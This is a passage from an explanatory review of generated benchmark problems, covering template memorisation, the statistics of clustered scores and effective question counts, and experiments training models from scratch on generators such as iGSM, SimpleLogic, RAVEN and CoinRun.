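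Templates take even less space per problem solved. If each one takes 1,000 characters, enough for its wording and a written-out solution, a hundred templates take 800,000 bits, or about 0.006% of the same model's capacity. That is enough to solve every instance the generator can produce. All 7,473 templates in TemplateGSM would take about 0.4%. These are probably overestimates, since English text compresses well and many templates share solution steps.

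The short list can replace the long table because the answers follow a rule. The storage calculation counts each answer as a separate random fact, but every answer to the pencil template comes from B × N ÷ C. Basareh and colleagues observed a simple version of this effect. A model of a given size could memorise more of their facts when some followed from others, as with relations that hold in both directions.

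Li's results suggest that the same distinction holds in full-sized models. Li tested models of known size on 1,400 factual questions, many very obscure, and found that newer models answered no more of them correctly than older models with the same number of parameters. Scores on standard benchmarks, though, have risen quickly among models of the same size. Li concludes that procedures such as reasoning compress into fewer parameters as training improves, but facts do not. Li did not test templates, but a template with its solution steps is much more like a procedure than like a list of facts.

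The problem space is therefore too large for a model to store every answer, but its size doesn't rule out storing the answers to one published test set or a list of templates.

### Whether a model has to run out of room first

A model with spare capacity could in principle memorise its training instances and never learn a rule. At 10 bits per answer, the 7-billion-parameter model could store 1.4 billion answers. Morris and colleagues found some support for this when they repeated their experiment with text from the web. Their models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity, and only then began to improve on new text. The researchers suggest that a model that can no longer store items separately has to share information between them. If this held for generated problems, a generator would need to supply more training instances than the model can store before variety helped.

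Song and Ye found that a model can learn the rule much earlier. They trained small models on division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around at a prime p as hours do on a clock. Each model saw half of all possible divisions and had to solve the rest. For p = 113, the training half has 6,328 answers, or about 43,000 bits, which should fit in roughly 55,000 parameters. Yet many models large enough to memorise their training answers solved the unseen divisions as soon as they had mastered the training half, without memorising them first.

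Song and Ye explain this as a race. They measured how long models took to memorise random answers and found that it depended on the share of the model's capacity the data would fill:

> passes through the data ≈ 12 × e^(11.1 × share of capacity)

By this formula, data that fill a tenth of a model's capacity take about 37 passes to memorise, and data that fill half take about 3,100. A model tends to learn the rule if it can do so in fewer passes than memorising would take. Larger models memorise faster, so they often memorise first and learn the rule later. With the larger primes 197 and 199, which give more training problems, no model size memorised first in all ten runs.

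More variety can therefore help long before storage runs out, by making memorisation slower than learning a single method that solves all the problems. But the unseen divisions all had the same prime and the same form as the training problems, so the experiment shows how variety prevents instance memorisation and does not test template memorisation.

### A theorem about templates

Boix-Adserà, Saremi and colleagues (2024), in *When can transformers reason with abstract symbols?*, proved a result about this kind of learning for transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models. Their templates are strings in which some positions are "wildcards". One of their examples is:

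> If α gives β 5 γ, how many γ does β have?

Replacing the wildcards α, β and γ with Alice, Bob and oranges produces an instance of the template. Different wildcards must get different symbols, and none may appear in the template's fixed text. Each template has its own answer, which here is 5. In a template task, the model trains on random instances of a fixed set of templates and must then give the right answer for instances with symbols that never appeared in training.

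The theorem requires variety in the symbols. Boix-Adserà and colleagues measure it with a number ρ, which they find by taking the symbol that turns up most often in the wildcards of any one template. If it appears in one instance out of ten, ρ is 10. With n training examples, the error on new symbols is at most:

> C × √(log(1/δ)/n) + C × √(1/ρ)

C is a constant that depends on the templates and the network's settings. The bound can fail with probability δ, plus an amount that shrinks quickly as n grows. More examples reduce the bound's first term but not its second, so generating more instances from the same short lists of names does not reduce the guaranteed error to zero.

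This measure of variety grows much more slowly than the size of the problem space. The pencil template has 20 names and 10 objects, and each object appears in a tenth of the instances, so ρ is 10. Adding a list of ten shops and another of ten towns would multiply the number of texts by 100 but leave ρ at 10. To make the second term ten times smaller, ρ has to reach 1,000, which requires at least 1,000 values for every slot. Uneven draws also lower ρ. If half of all instances were about Maya, ρ would be 2. The formula gives only an upper limit on the error, so a low ρ does not prove that a model will fail.

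The proof compares instances with each other. For example, with the templates αα ("same") and αβ ("different"), the instances AA and BB have no symbols in common. But when the symbols are varied enough, AA and BB are related in the same way to most of the other training examples, because both repeat a symbol and few of the others contain A or B. The same is true of CC, even if C is new. The trained network gives CC roughly the average answer of the training examples with this pattern of relations, which is the answer for "same".

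This works only if the network can detect the pattern. A transformer can, because its attention mechanism compares positions within an input and so detects the repeat in AA. Boix-Adserà and colleagues also prove that a simpler, fully connected network never succeeds on new symbols, however much data it is trained on.

The theorem covers a one-layer transformer of unlimited width in which only the final layer learns and everything else keeps its random starting values, which is far from ordinary training. It also assumes that no string matches two templates. The value of C is unknown, and in experiments even a task with two short templates took a surprisingly large number of examples. The guarantee also fails when the answer is a new symbol. Boix-Adserà and colleagues prove that wide transformers do not learn to copy a symbol they have never seen, at least early in training, unless each attention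 head gets one extra parameter.

For benchmarks, the theorem's most important restriction is that each template has a single fixed answer. The theorem covers changing Maya to Omar but not changing 3 boxes to 5, since a new number usually means a new answer. Under these definitions, the pencil template counts as 310 templates, one for each valid combination of numbers. The theorem gives no guarantee for a combination that was missing from training, or for any other held-out template.

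### What near-duplicates leave behind

Instances of one template are also near-duplicates as text. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, tested whether training on near-duplicates of a text helps a model memorise it. They wrote 200 reference passages of 100 tokens and inserted half of them, each with nine altered versions, into a collection of books. After training existing models on the books, they measured how well the models' predictions revealed which passages had been included. They then worked out how many exact copies would have had the same effect.

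A copy with 10% of its tokens replaced contributed 0.60 to 0.65 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy, depending on the model. With half the tokens replaced, the figure was 0.13 to 0.19. For paraphrases, which keep the meaning but change more of the wording, it was 0.13 to 0.34, with higher values for those that shared more phrases with the original. Memorisation apparently depends mainly on shared words and much less on shared meaning.

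In the question about Omar's marbles, 8 of the 27 words (about 30%) come from slots. If the results carried over, each instance would reinforce another between a fifth and half as much as an exact copy would. Shilov and colleagues found similar cases in real training data, in a series of Wikipedia articles on French communes that differ only in the name and a few details.

In this way, a model probably builds up memory of the wording that the instances share, not of any particular answer, because the answers differ from one instance to the next. It may therefore learn to recognise the pencil template very reliably, which is the first step of template memorisation. Rewriting the sentences should weaken this effect more than changing a name or a number. The link to test scores is indirect, because the experiment measured memory for passages, not success at solving problems, and used models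 with at most 2.7 billion parameters. It also does not show what happens when a model trains on problems that share a test item's meaning but few of its words.

### Whether learning the template is cheating

Boix-Adserà and colleagues describe success on new symbols as reasoning. It could just as accurately be called template memorisation, since the model matches the new instance to a known template and returns that template's answer. Papers on benchmarks disagree in a similar way. Srivastava and colleagues call learning a solution strategy from similar problems "genuine algorithmic learning" and say that BeyondBench is designed to measure it, while Angulo and colleagues list familiar templates as a form of contamination. Shilov and colleagues warn that near-duplicates in training data can inflate scores, including those on reasoning tests.

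Morris and colleagues formally divide what a model has learned from its data into generalisation, which is knowledge of the process that produced the data, and unintended memorisation, which is knowledge of the particular dataset. This definition doesn't settle whether a model has memorised a benchmark, because applying it requires a decision about what the process is. If the process is the generator, everything a model knows about the pencil template counts as generalisation, but if it is school mathematics as a whole, the same model's knowledge that this test-maker always mentions the boxes first counts as memorisation.

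Srivastava and colleagues trained five models on 66,000 BeyondBench instances generated with one random seed and tested them on instances generated with another. Scores rose by 12 to 22 percentage points. Srivastava and colleagues argue that the two sets did not overlap and that the models must therefore have learned real algorithms. A few small tasks, such as N-Queens, probably did repeat questions across the two sets, but those repeats are unlikely to explain most of the gain.

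The gain changes what the scores mean. After training on problems from the generator, Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, rose from 24.8% to 47.1%. It overtook the 14-billion-parameter version, which had no such training and scored 41.3%. The smaller model is the better choice for someone who needs a model to do BeyondBench's tasks, but a reader who takes the ranking as a measure of general reasoning would probably be misled. Srivastava and colleagues conclude from a further test that skills learned this way do not transfer between easy and hard problems. Their evidence is thin, as it comes from one model and two mixtures of training data, but it hardly supports reading the scores as general reasoning ability.

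The dispute is therefore mostly about what people use the scores to claim. If a shop's orders always arrive in the same form, a stored template is all it needs. But if a developer cites the same score as evidence that the model can solve unfamiliar problems, a stored template could also explain the score, and testing the model on more instances of the template will not rule that out.

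## How much evidence the extra variants add

A test with a million variants of 100 seed problems is more precise than a test with 100 questions, but the gain is limited, even if the model has memorised nothing. Each variant inherits its solution steps, and much of its difficulty, from its seed problem. If the test-maker had happened to pick 100 easier seed problems, most of the variants would have been easier too.

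### The variance of a score

Suppose a benchmark has S templates, which are a random sample of those the test-maker could have written, and n instances of each. The model's score can differ for two reasons from the score it would get across all possible templates:

- Templates differ in difficulty. The model might solve 90% of the instances of one template and 50% of another. The between-template variance, B, measures how widely these success rates vary.
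- Results also vary within a template. If the model solves a share p of a template's instances, a single right-or-wrong result has variance p(1 − p). The within-template variance, W, is the average of this over the templates.

Averaging n instances of a template divides W by n. It does nothing to B, because all n instances share the same template. Averaging over S templates then divides both by S:

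> variance of the mean score = (B + W/n) / S

The square root of this variance is the standard error, the typical distance between the measured score and the true one. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the score.

Suppose a model solves 90% of the instances for half the templates and 50% for the other half. Its true score is 70%, B is 0.04 and W is 0.17. With 100 templates and one instance of each, the standard error is 4.6 percentage points. It falls to 2.2 points with 20 instances of each and 2.0 points with 10,000 of each. Treating that last test as a million independent questions would give a standard error of 0.05 points, over 40 times too small.

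### The effective number of questions

The correlation between two instances of the same template is r = B/(B + W), which is 0.19 in this example. It determines how many independent questions, each from a different template, would give the same precision. One such question has variance B + W, so N of them have variance (B + W)/N. Setting this equal to the variance above gives the effective number of questions:

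> N = Sn / (1 + (n − 1)r)

If r is 0, all Sn items count in full, but if r is 1, the model gets either all or none of a template's instances right, so the test gives only as much evidence as S questions. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, came close to this extreme by asking each of 225 questions 30 times with settings that made the answers nearly identical. According to the paper, counting all 6,750 answers as independent would make the standard errors about 5.5 times too small (the square root of 30).

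For any r above 0, the effective number has a ceiling of S/r. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula by n gives S/(1/n + (1 − 1/n)r), which approaches S/r as n grows. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, credit the formula to the survey statistician Leslie Kish. In a survey, members of one household tend to give similar answers, so interviewing all of them adds less than interviewing the same number of strangers. Bay and Yearick apply the formula to repeated answers to one question and show that the effective number reaches half its ceiling at n = (1 − r)/r. That is nine instances per template if r is 0.1, and two if r is 1/3.

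A plausible value for r is 1/3. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, works through a case in which the model's success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 100%. The example concerns repeated answers to the same question, but the same arithmetic applies to templates. The variance between templates (B) is 1/12 and the average variance within a template (W) is 1/6, so r = B/(B + W) = 1/3, and each template is worth at most three independent questions.

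### Measurements on 100 templates

Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, measured these quantities on a real benchmark. They translated the 100 GSM-Symbolic templates into 15 languages and drew 20 instances of each, for a total of 2,000 problems per language. They tested dozens of open-weight models, which scored about 3 points lower on the variants than on the original questions.

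One model's score in one language had a standard error of 2.29 points, so its 95% confidence interval extends about 4.5 points either way. Halving the error would take about 400 templates. Adding instances helps much less. Going from 5 to 10 instances per template cuts the standard error by 6%, and going from 10 to 20 cuts it by 3%. Unlimited further instances would cut it by at most another 3.4%, to about 2.2 points.

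Enevoldsen and colleagues do not report r, but it can be calculated from their figures. With 20 instances per template, differences between templates account for 93% of the variance and W/20 accounts for the other 7%, so W is about 1.5 times B and r is about 0.4. The effective number of items is then 2,000/(1 + 19 × 0.4), or about 230. Adding more variants of the same templates cannot raise it above about 250.

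Comparing the variants with the original questions gives a similar answer. Enevoldsen and colleagues estimate that about 213 original questions would match the precision of the 2,000 variants, so adding 1,900 variants improved precision about as much as writing another 113 questions by hand would have.

The ceiling is low partly because this generator varies only names, numbers and surface details. Enevoldsen and colleagues expect that changing the structure of the problems would shift variance from B to W and make further instances more useful. If r fell to 0.1, for example, the same 2,000 items would provide as much evidence as about 690 independent questions.

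### Why rankings settle sooner than scores

Ranking the models on 10 templates gave nearly the same order as the full set, with a rank correlation of 0.96, but the standard error of a single score was 7.26 points. With 50 templates, the correlation was 0.99.

Rankings settle sooner than scores because all the models are given the same test. If the templates happen to be hard, every score falls, but the order may not change. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) explains that difficulty common to all models cancels out when they are compared. The remaining error comes from tasks that suit one model better than another.

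The figure of 0.96 is somewhat inflated, though, because the full ranking includes the 10 templates, so the two rankings are not independent, and because the models ranged widely in size, which makes them easier to rank. Separating two similar models takes many more questions. Under assumptions that Miller considers reasonable, detecting a 3-point difference 80% of the time takes about 970 independent questions. If r were also 0.4 for the differences between the models' scores, detecting that difference would take at least 390 templates, however many instances each one had.

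### Clustered standard errors

Test-makers can allow for the correlation without estimating r. Miller recommends the clustered standard error, a method from the social sciences that groups related questions into clusters. Here, the variants from each template form a cluster. The calculation subtracts the overall mean from each item's score, adds up the differences within each cluster, squares each cluster's total, and adds the squares. It then takes the square root and divides by the number of items.

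Suppose a model answers 10, 9, 6 and 3 instances correctly on four templates with 10 instances each. The mean is 7, so the four scores differ from it by +3, +2, −1 and −4, and the squares of these differences add up to 30. The clustered standard error is √30 ÷ 40, or 13.7 percentage points. The ordinary formula, which treats the 40 instances as independent, gives 7.2 points.

Miller calculated both kinds of error for Anthropic models on three well-known benchmarks. Their clusters are not templates, but they create the same problem. The last column follows from the ratio of the two errors:

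| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Clustered error ÷ ordinary error | Effective questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (questions about passages) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 | about 1,030 |
| RACE-H (questions about passages) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 | about 2,900 |
| MGSM (the same problems in ten languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 | about 710 |

The correction can change which differences between models look real. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) contains 5,180 questions about repairing industrial equipment, generated from 118 rules written by experts. Confidence intervals based on rules were 3.2 times wider than those based on questions. A test comparing the top two models found no significant difference either way, but the p-value was 0.15 when the test treated the questions as independent and 0.51 when it used the rules.

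De Silva and colleagues also report an r of 0.896, which would make the whole set worth only about 130 independent questions. That is hard to reconcile with their other results. Their wider intervals imply an r of roughly 0.2, which would make the set worth about 500. If r were near 0.9, models would get nearly all or nearly none of the questions right for most rules, but on average they did so for only 18.8% of rules.

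Schröder (2026), in *The Frontier Must Grow*, trained a small model in three rounds to predict the output of short computer programs, and repeated the process four times. The model was tested on 889 programs from 25 templates. In one run, it gained 93 correct answers in the third round and lost 39, which would be extremely unlikely by chance if the programs were independent. All four runs showed a significant gain on this kind of test, but only one still showed a clear gain when Schröder clustered the results by template.

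Schröder then tested the models on a new exam with 2,340 programs from 78 templates. The third round added an average of 2.9 points across the four runs (95% interval 1.1 to 5.0, allowing for variation between templates and between runs). The improvement was therefore probably real, but the first exam had too few templates to show it reliably in a single run.

Leaderboards need a further correction because they compare many models at once. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models and tested every pair. At least one pair appeared to differ in 19% of the simulations, although the intended error rate was 5%. The paper recommends correcting for the number of comparisons and using a statistical model that includes both the clusters and the individual questions. Software for comparing models'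 test results includes the Python library *evalci* (2026).

### What more instances are good for

The limit of S/r applies to claims about templates beyond those in the test. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), guidance from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes "benchmark accuracy" on a fixed set of questions from "generalized accuracy" on similar questions. The same distinction applies to templates. If a claim concerns only the 100 templates in the test, B drops out of the formula and every extra instance reduces the standard error. For the scores that Enevoldsen and colleagues measured, the standard error would be about 0.6 points with 2,000 items and less than 0.03 points with a million.

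Testing several instances of each template also shows how consistently a model handles that kind of problem. With only one instance per template, a model that always solves 70% of the templates and never solves the rest can't be distinguished from one that solves every template 70% of the time. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the guidance, describes a similar contrast between questions about tables and questions about logical fallacies. Models averaged about 83% on both sets. On the table questions, results were more consistent across repeated attempts at the same question, but scores varied more from one question to another.

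Consistent results do not show why a model succeeds. De Silva and colleagues found that accuracy varied about three times as much between rules as it would if all rules were equally hard. They attribute part of this variation to models recognising the shapes of rules. Both template memorisation and ordinary differences in difficulty would produce such a pattern.

Adding more templates from the same test-maker also helps only up to a point, because they may all share that person's habits. Hardy and colleagues found a comparable problem in tests of AI agents, where most of the uncertainty about model rankings came from how few "scaffolds" (the software through which a model acts) each benchmark used. Adding infinitely many similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the rankings by at most 0.097 on a scale from 0 to 1. Spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks raised the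 projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75.

### Choosing between templates and instances

The best number of instances per template, n, depends on their relative costs, since people have to write and check each template, while an instance needs only computing time. For a fixed budget, the standard error is smallest when n is the square root of (cost of a template ÷ cost of an instance) × W/B. With the variances from *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, n is about 12 if a template costs as much as 100 instances.

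The table below uses the same variances (B = 0.049, W = 0.073, r = 0.4) and assumes new templates would be as varied as the existing ones. On these figures, 400 templates with one instance each give a more precise score than a million variants of 100 templates.

| Templates | Instances of each | Total items | Effective questions | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 200 | 2,000 | 25 | 7.0 |
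| 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 233 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 250 | 2.2 |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 400 | 1.7 |
| 400 | 5 | 2,000 | 769 | 1.3 |
| 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 0.8 |

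## Models trained from scratch on generated problems

Outsiders rarely know exactly what a released language model was trained on, so when it solves a generated problem, they cannot rule out that the template was in its training data. Researchers can remove that doubt by training a small model from scratch only on a generator's output, because they then know every problem in the training data.

Some models trained from scratch on generated problems solved problems whose sequence of solution steps had never appeared in training. Others were trained on hundreds of thousands of varied problems and still relied on a pattern the generator had introduced by accident.

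### How iGSM builds a problem

Ye, Xu and colleagues aimed to rule out template memorisation in another part of *Physics of Language Models*, the series that estimated storage at about 2 bits per parameter. Their generator, iGSM, produces arithmetic word problems with random structures.

It starts from one of four hierarchies of things, such as schools, classrooms, backpacks and stationery, with about 100 items at each level. It picks a few items and decides which contain which. Each such link is a quantity that the problem will state, for example the number of satchels in each film studio. The generator then decides how to calculate each quantity, which can be a random number or depend on up to four other inputs. Finally, it writes one sentence per stated quantity, shuffles the sentences and adds a question. Here is a small problem of this kind, in simpler wording than iGSM uses:

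> Each film studio contains 3 more daypacks than satchels. Riverview High has 9 film studios. Central High has twice as many film studios as there are satchels in each film studio. Each film studio contains 4 satchels. How many backpacks does Central High have?

Each film studio has 4 satchels and 4 + 3 = 7 daypacks, which makes 11 backpacks. Central High has 2 × 4 = 8 film studios, so it has 8 × 11 = 88 backpacks. To keep numbers small, iGSM uses the remainder after dividing by 23, so the expected answer is 88 − 3 × 23 = 19. No sentence gives the number of backpacks in a film studio, so the solver has to know that satchels and daypacks are both backpacks. The sentence about Riverview High is irrelevant.

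This problem counts as five operations in iGSM, one for each quantity in the solution. Problems in the medium training set take up to 15 operations, and those in the hard set take up to 21. Every training problem comes with a worked solution that calculates only the quantities needed for the answer, one per sentence.

### Counting solution templates

Ye and colleagues reduce each worked solution to a "solution template". They replace all numbers with zeros, rename the variables in order of appearance, and replace each name with its type (stated in the problem or implied by the hierarchy). The template keeps the sequence of steps and which earlier results each step uses, but not the problem's irrelevant sentences or sentence order. By this definition, all 62,000 instances of the pencil template share one solution template.

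The medium problems, with 15 operations, have at least 7 billion solution templates, and the hard ones, with 21 operations, have at least 90 trillion. Ye and colleagues estimated these numbers using the birthday effect, by which a large sample without repeats implies a large number of templates. If all templates were equally likely, a repeat would become more likely than not after about 98,500 draws from 7 billion, or about 11 million draws from 90 trillion. Unlike BeyondBench's count of inputs, this method does not count the same solution twice. If some templates are drawn more often than others, it is more likely to underestimate the total than to overestimate it.

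The count treats the order of the steps as part of the template. The backpack problem has one set of relationships but three solution templates, because the solver can work out the number of film studios before the daypacks, after them, or after adding up the backpacks. Longer problems usually allow many more orders, so the number of different structures must be well below the published figures.

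Even so, there are far too many templates for the main model to store. Its 124 million parameters, at 2 bits each, could hold about 250 million bits, or a thirtieth of a bit for each of the 7 billion templates. Training on the hard set used 51.2 million windows of text. Even if every window had held ten problems, the model would have been trained on at most 0.0006% of the 90 trillion templates.

Ye and colleagues also made sure that no solution template appeared in both training and test. Their program turns each template into a number (a hash) and divides it by 23. Templates with a remainder from 0 to 16 are used for training, and the rest, about a quarter of all templates, are used only for testing.

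### What success on new templates rules out

The model trained on medium problems solved 99% of new problems with 15 operations, with every step correct. It also solved 77% of problems with 23 operations, though it had trained on none with more than 15. A model trained on problems with up to 21 operations solved about 84% of those with 32. That figure is the best result from two training runs and two ways of generating the answer.

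The models could not have produced these results just by storing complete templates. The theorem of Boix-Adserà and colleagues does not cover these results either, because it gives no guarantee for held-out templates.

Comparing models with different numbers of layers gives further evidence against memorisation. Earlier work in the same series found that the number of facts a model can store depends on its total size, and hardly at all on its number of layers. On iGSM, a model with 20 layers averaged 94.0% across the tests, while a model with 4 layers and about twice as many parameters averaged 68.6%. If the models were looking up stored solutions, the larger one should have done better.

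The number of templates does not by itself prove that a model reasons, because every solution combines the same few kinds of step, such as copying a value, adding a constant, multiplying two quantities or totalling everything in a category. A model that has learned these steps and how to choose the next one can handle trillions of combinations. Some test templates may differ from a training template only in the order of two steps, which is enough to give them a different hash and so count them as different templates.

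The split and the longer problems are stronger evidence against memorisation than the number of solution templates. If iGSM had only 10,000 templates, the same split would still show that a model could solve problems whose templates it had not seen. The large number of templates also means that the model could not realistically have learned to solve the training problems by storing them whole.

Ye and colleagues conclude that the model has learned "some reasoning skill". That is fair if the skill means solving iGSM problems. All the tests came from the same generator, so they cannot show whether what the model learned works on other kinds of problems. In 2024, GPT-4o did little better than guessing on iGSM problems with 11 or more operations, even with five worked examples and easier arithmetic. The 124-million-parameter model did far better on these problems, although GPT-4o is clearly the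 better general reasoner.

### Correct answers from faulty steps

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) repeated the medium experiment and checked answers and solution steps separately. Its program compares each step with the relationships in the problem, so it detects when a model uses the wrong quantity even if the arithmetic is right.

| Operations | Original study: all steps correct | Repeat: answer correct | Repeat: answer and steps correct |
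|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 99.1% | 98.8% | 98.3% |
| 20 | 91.8% | 83.3% | 77.0% |
| 21 | 87.9% | 77.8% | 68.1% |
| 22 | 84.0% | 67.8% | 53.2% |
| 23 | 76.8% | 58.0% | 39.7% |

The main result held up, as the model solved problems with held-out solution templates almost perfectly at 15 operations. On longer problems, its accuracy was much lower than the original study reported and varied from run to run. A second run with the same recipe got only 47.3% of answers right at 23 operations, and doubling the training of another model barely helped at that length.

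At 23 operations, 31.6% of the correct answers followed faulty steps. About half of these faulty solutions were garbled or used a quantity before defining it. Most of the others used the wrong quantity, but the answer was still correct because that quantity happened to have the same value as the right one, or because a later step multiplied the mistake by zero. With only 23 possible values, such coincidences are fairly common, and a model that always answered 0 would be right about 15% of the time. A score based only on final answers can therefore overstate how often the method was right, especially on problems longer than those in training.

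Puduppully and colleagues also trained a model on questions and answers without worked steps. It got 87.6% right on a test with the same mix of problem lengths as the training data, but most of those problems were short. The generator sets the length by drawing two random numbers and keeping the smaller, so problems with one operation are about 29 times as common as problems with 15. On problems with 15 operations, the model scored only 24.7%, compared with 98.8% for the model trained on worked steps. Without those steps, training on millions of varied problems was evidently not enough for the model to learn long calculations.

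The same study found a pattern in the generator's output that may have made the models look better at planning than they were. Ye and colleagues had found that their models almost never calculated an irrelevant quantity. Before the model wrote any of its solution, simple classifiers trained on its internal activity could also identify which quantities a 15-operation answer needed, with 99.8% accuracy. Ye and colleagues took both results as signs that the model plans ahead.

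However, every training question asks for the quantity at the end of the chain of calculations, such as the number of backpacks at Central High. A model could therefore learn to calculate towards the end of the chain while making little use of the question. To test this, Puduppully and colleagues kept the text of the problems but asked for a different quantity, as Ye and colleagues had done. In the backpack problem, the new question might ask for the number of daypacks in each film studio. A model that had learned to calculate towards the end of the chain would get that number and carry on to the total.

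This happened, but not often. For problems generated with 20 operations, the share of correct solutions with unneeded steps rose from 0.4% to 3.7%. In larger problems with more to leave out, it rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Between 89% and 97% of the unneeded quantities lay on the path to the old answer. Puduppully and colleagues rightly conclude that the standard test cannot distinguish planning from following the chain. But more than 90% of the correct solutions to the new questions had no unneeded steps, so the model must have been using the question most of the time.

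The position of the question is a cue left by the generator, a feature that helps predict the answer or the solution steps in that generator's output but is not part of the skill. It did limited harm here, but similar cues did far more in several earlier experiments.

### Logic problems drawn in two ways

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, trained BERT, a language model from 2018, on simple logic problems, called SimpleLogic. Each problem gives some facts about Alice, some rules and a statement to check. For example, suppose Alice is kind, anyone kind is brave, and anyone brave and calm is wise. The rules prove that Alice is brave, but not that she is wise, because nothing shows that she is calm. The adjectives have no meaning beyond the rules.

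A problem can use up to 30 adjectives from a list of 150, and there are more than 10³¹ ways to choose 30 of them, before any rules are added. BERT was also large enough for the task. Zhang and colleagues set its parameters by hand so that it worked through the rules one layer at a time, and this version solved every problem that took up to ten steps.

Drawing problems with equal probability would not have produced useful training data. Over 99.99% of all possible problems have the maximum of 30 adjectives and 120 rules, simply because there are so many more ways to write long problems than short ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore tried two other methods, both of which can produce any problem in the space:

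- Rules first: the program chooses random facts and rules, then works out which statements they prove.
- Answers first: the program decides which statements are true, then chooses facts and rules that fit.

They generated 560,000 problems with each method, spread equally over depths from 0 to 6 (roughly, the number of reasoning steps needed). The table shows the percentage of correct answers, where random guessing would get 50%. The last row is for a slightly altered answers-first method, which tends to produce problems where a statement can be proved in more than one way.

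| Training problems | Test problems | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules first | Rules first | 99.9% | 99.7% | 98.3% | 95.5% |
| Rules first | Answers first | 99.8% | 99.3% | 90.4% | 57.3% |
| Answers first | Answers first | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.0% |
| Answers first | Rules first | 97.3% | 53.0% | 59.5% | 69.2% |
| Both | Answers first, altered | 98.1% | 92.5% | 65.8% | 55.2% |

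The rows other than the first and third show that the model had not learned logic, although the test problems came from the same space and followed the same rules of inference. A test-maker who had only the first and third rows would conclude that it had. Even after training on both kinds of problem, the model failed on the altered version, though it was nearly perfect on new problems of both kinds.

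One reason is that the number of rules is a clue to the answer. Adding a rule can never make a proven statement unprovable, so the more rules a problem has, the more likely the statement is to be true. Among rules-first problems, the statement was true in about half of those with 38 rules but in 92.7% of those with 80. The strength of this clue depends on how the program draws its problems, so a model that relies on it will do worse when that method changes.

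To measure the effect, Zhang and colleagues drew ten times as many problems and discarded some, so that true and false were equally common for every number of rules up to 80. At depth 6, the model trained on the original problems scored 95.5% on those problems and 88.3% on the balanced ones. On answers-first problems of the same depth, it scored 57.3%, while a new model trained on balanced problems scored 68.1%. The cue therefore caused some of the failure, but most of it had other causes.

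Removing several cues at once quickly increases the number of problems the generator has to draw. If a share p of the problems with some feature have the answer "true", balancing them means keeping all the false ones and an equal number of true ones. This takes 1 ÷ [2(1 − p)] draws for each problem kept. Among problems with 15 facts, 90.8% were true, so balancing them takes about 5.5 draws per problem kept. Among those whose average rule length also fell in a particular range, 97.5% were true, which raises the number to 20. Among those that also had exactly 58 rules, 99.1% were true, which raises it to 55.6.

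Later work suggests that Zhang and colleagues were too pessimistic in concluding that the countless cues of this kind make learning to reason from data difficult in general. Their model was trained without worked steps and had to give its verdict without writing any. On iGSM, the model trained without steps also failed on long problems, while the one trained with steps did well.

The mix of problem lengths also matters. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) studies a simplified transformer that must follow a chain of links and receives a reward only for a correct final answer. The paper proves that the transformer learns to take one correct step after another if a share c of its training problems is short. The proven upper bound on training time is proportional to 1/c, so it doubles if short problems become half as common. Experiments suggest that problems of medium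 length would also work. Similarly, Ye and colleagues made short problems more common because their models learned better that way.

### Answer options that reveal the answer

A generator can also leave a cue in the answer options. RAVEN, a collection of visual puzzles from 2019, imitates an intelligence test in which the test-taker sees a grid of shapes with one missing and picks it from eight options. RAVEN's generator made each wrong option by changing one attribute of the right answer.

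This gives the answer away. If the right answer is a large black triangle, the wrong options might include a small black triangle, a large grey triangle and a large black square. Most options are then large, most are black and most are triangles, so anyone who picks the most common size, colour and shape will find the right answer without looking at the puzzle. Neural networks learned to do this. When shown only the options, they chose correctly far more often than the 1 in 8 expected by chance.

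A repaired version, I-RAVEN, makes the options by repeated doubling. The program starts with the right answer and adds a copy with a different shape, then copies both with a different colour, then copies all four with a different size. Each attribute now has two values that appear four times each, so counting them doesn't identify the answer. The accuracy of networks that saw only the options fell to about chance. The puzzles and their rules stayed the same. Generating more puzzles with the old method would only have trained the networks further to count attribute values.

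### How many game levels are enough

Generated video games let researchers measure directly how much variety a model needs. The players are programs called agents, which learn by reinforcement learning, trying actions and adjusting their behaviour to earn more reward. In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues built CoinRun, a game in which a character crosses a level from left to right, avoiding obstacles and monsters, to collect a coin at the far end. A random seed determines each level. They trained agents on between 100 and 16,000 levels, or on an unlimited supply, and tested them on new ones. All the agents played for the same total time. They repeated the experiment with random mazes, in which the agent sees only its immediate surroundings.

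The table shows the share of levels solved, using the larger of two networks for CoinRun:

| Levels in training | CoinRun, training levels | CoinRun, new levels | Mazes, training levels | Mazes, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99% | 67% | – | – |
| 500 | 99% | 80% | – | – |
| 1,000 | 98% | 85% | 92% | 68% |
| 4,000 | 98% | 96% | 93% | 78% |
| 16,000 | 98% | 98% | 99% | 87% |
| 64,000 | – | – | 99% | 98% |
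| Unlimited | 98% | 98% | 99% | 99% |

The CoinRun agents trained on 100 levels had largely memorised how to play them. The gap in performance between training levels and new ones shrank steadily as the number of training levels grew, and had almost disappeared at 16,000. Closing the gap in mazes took about four times as many levels. The number of instances needed therefore varies, even between simple games with the same kind of agent.

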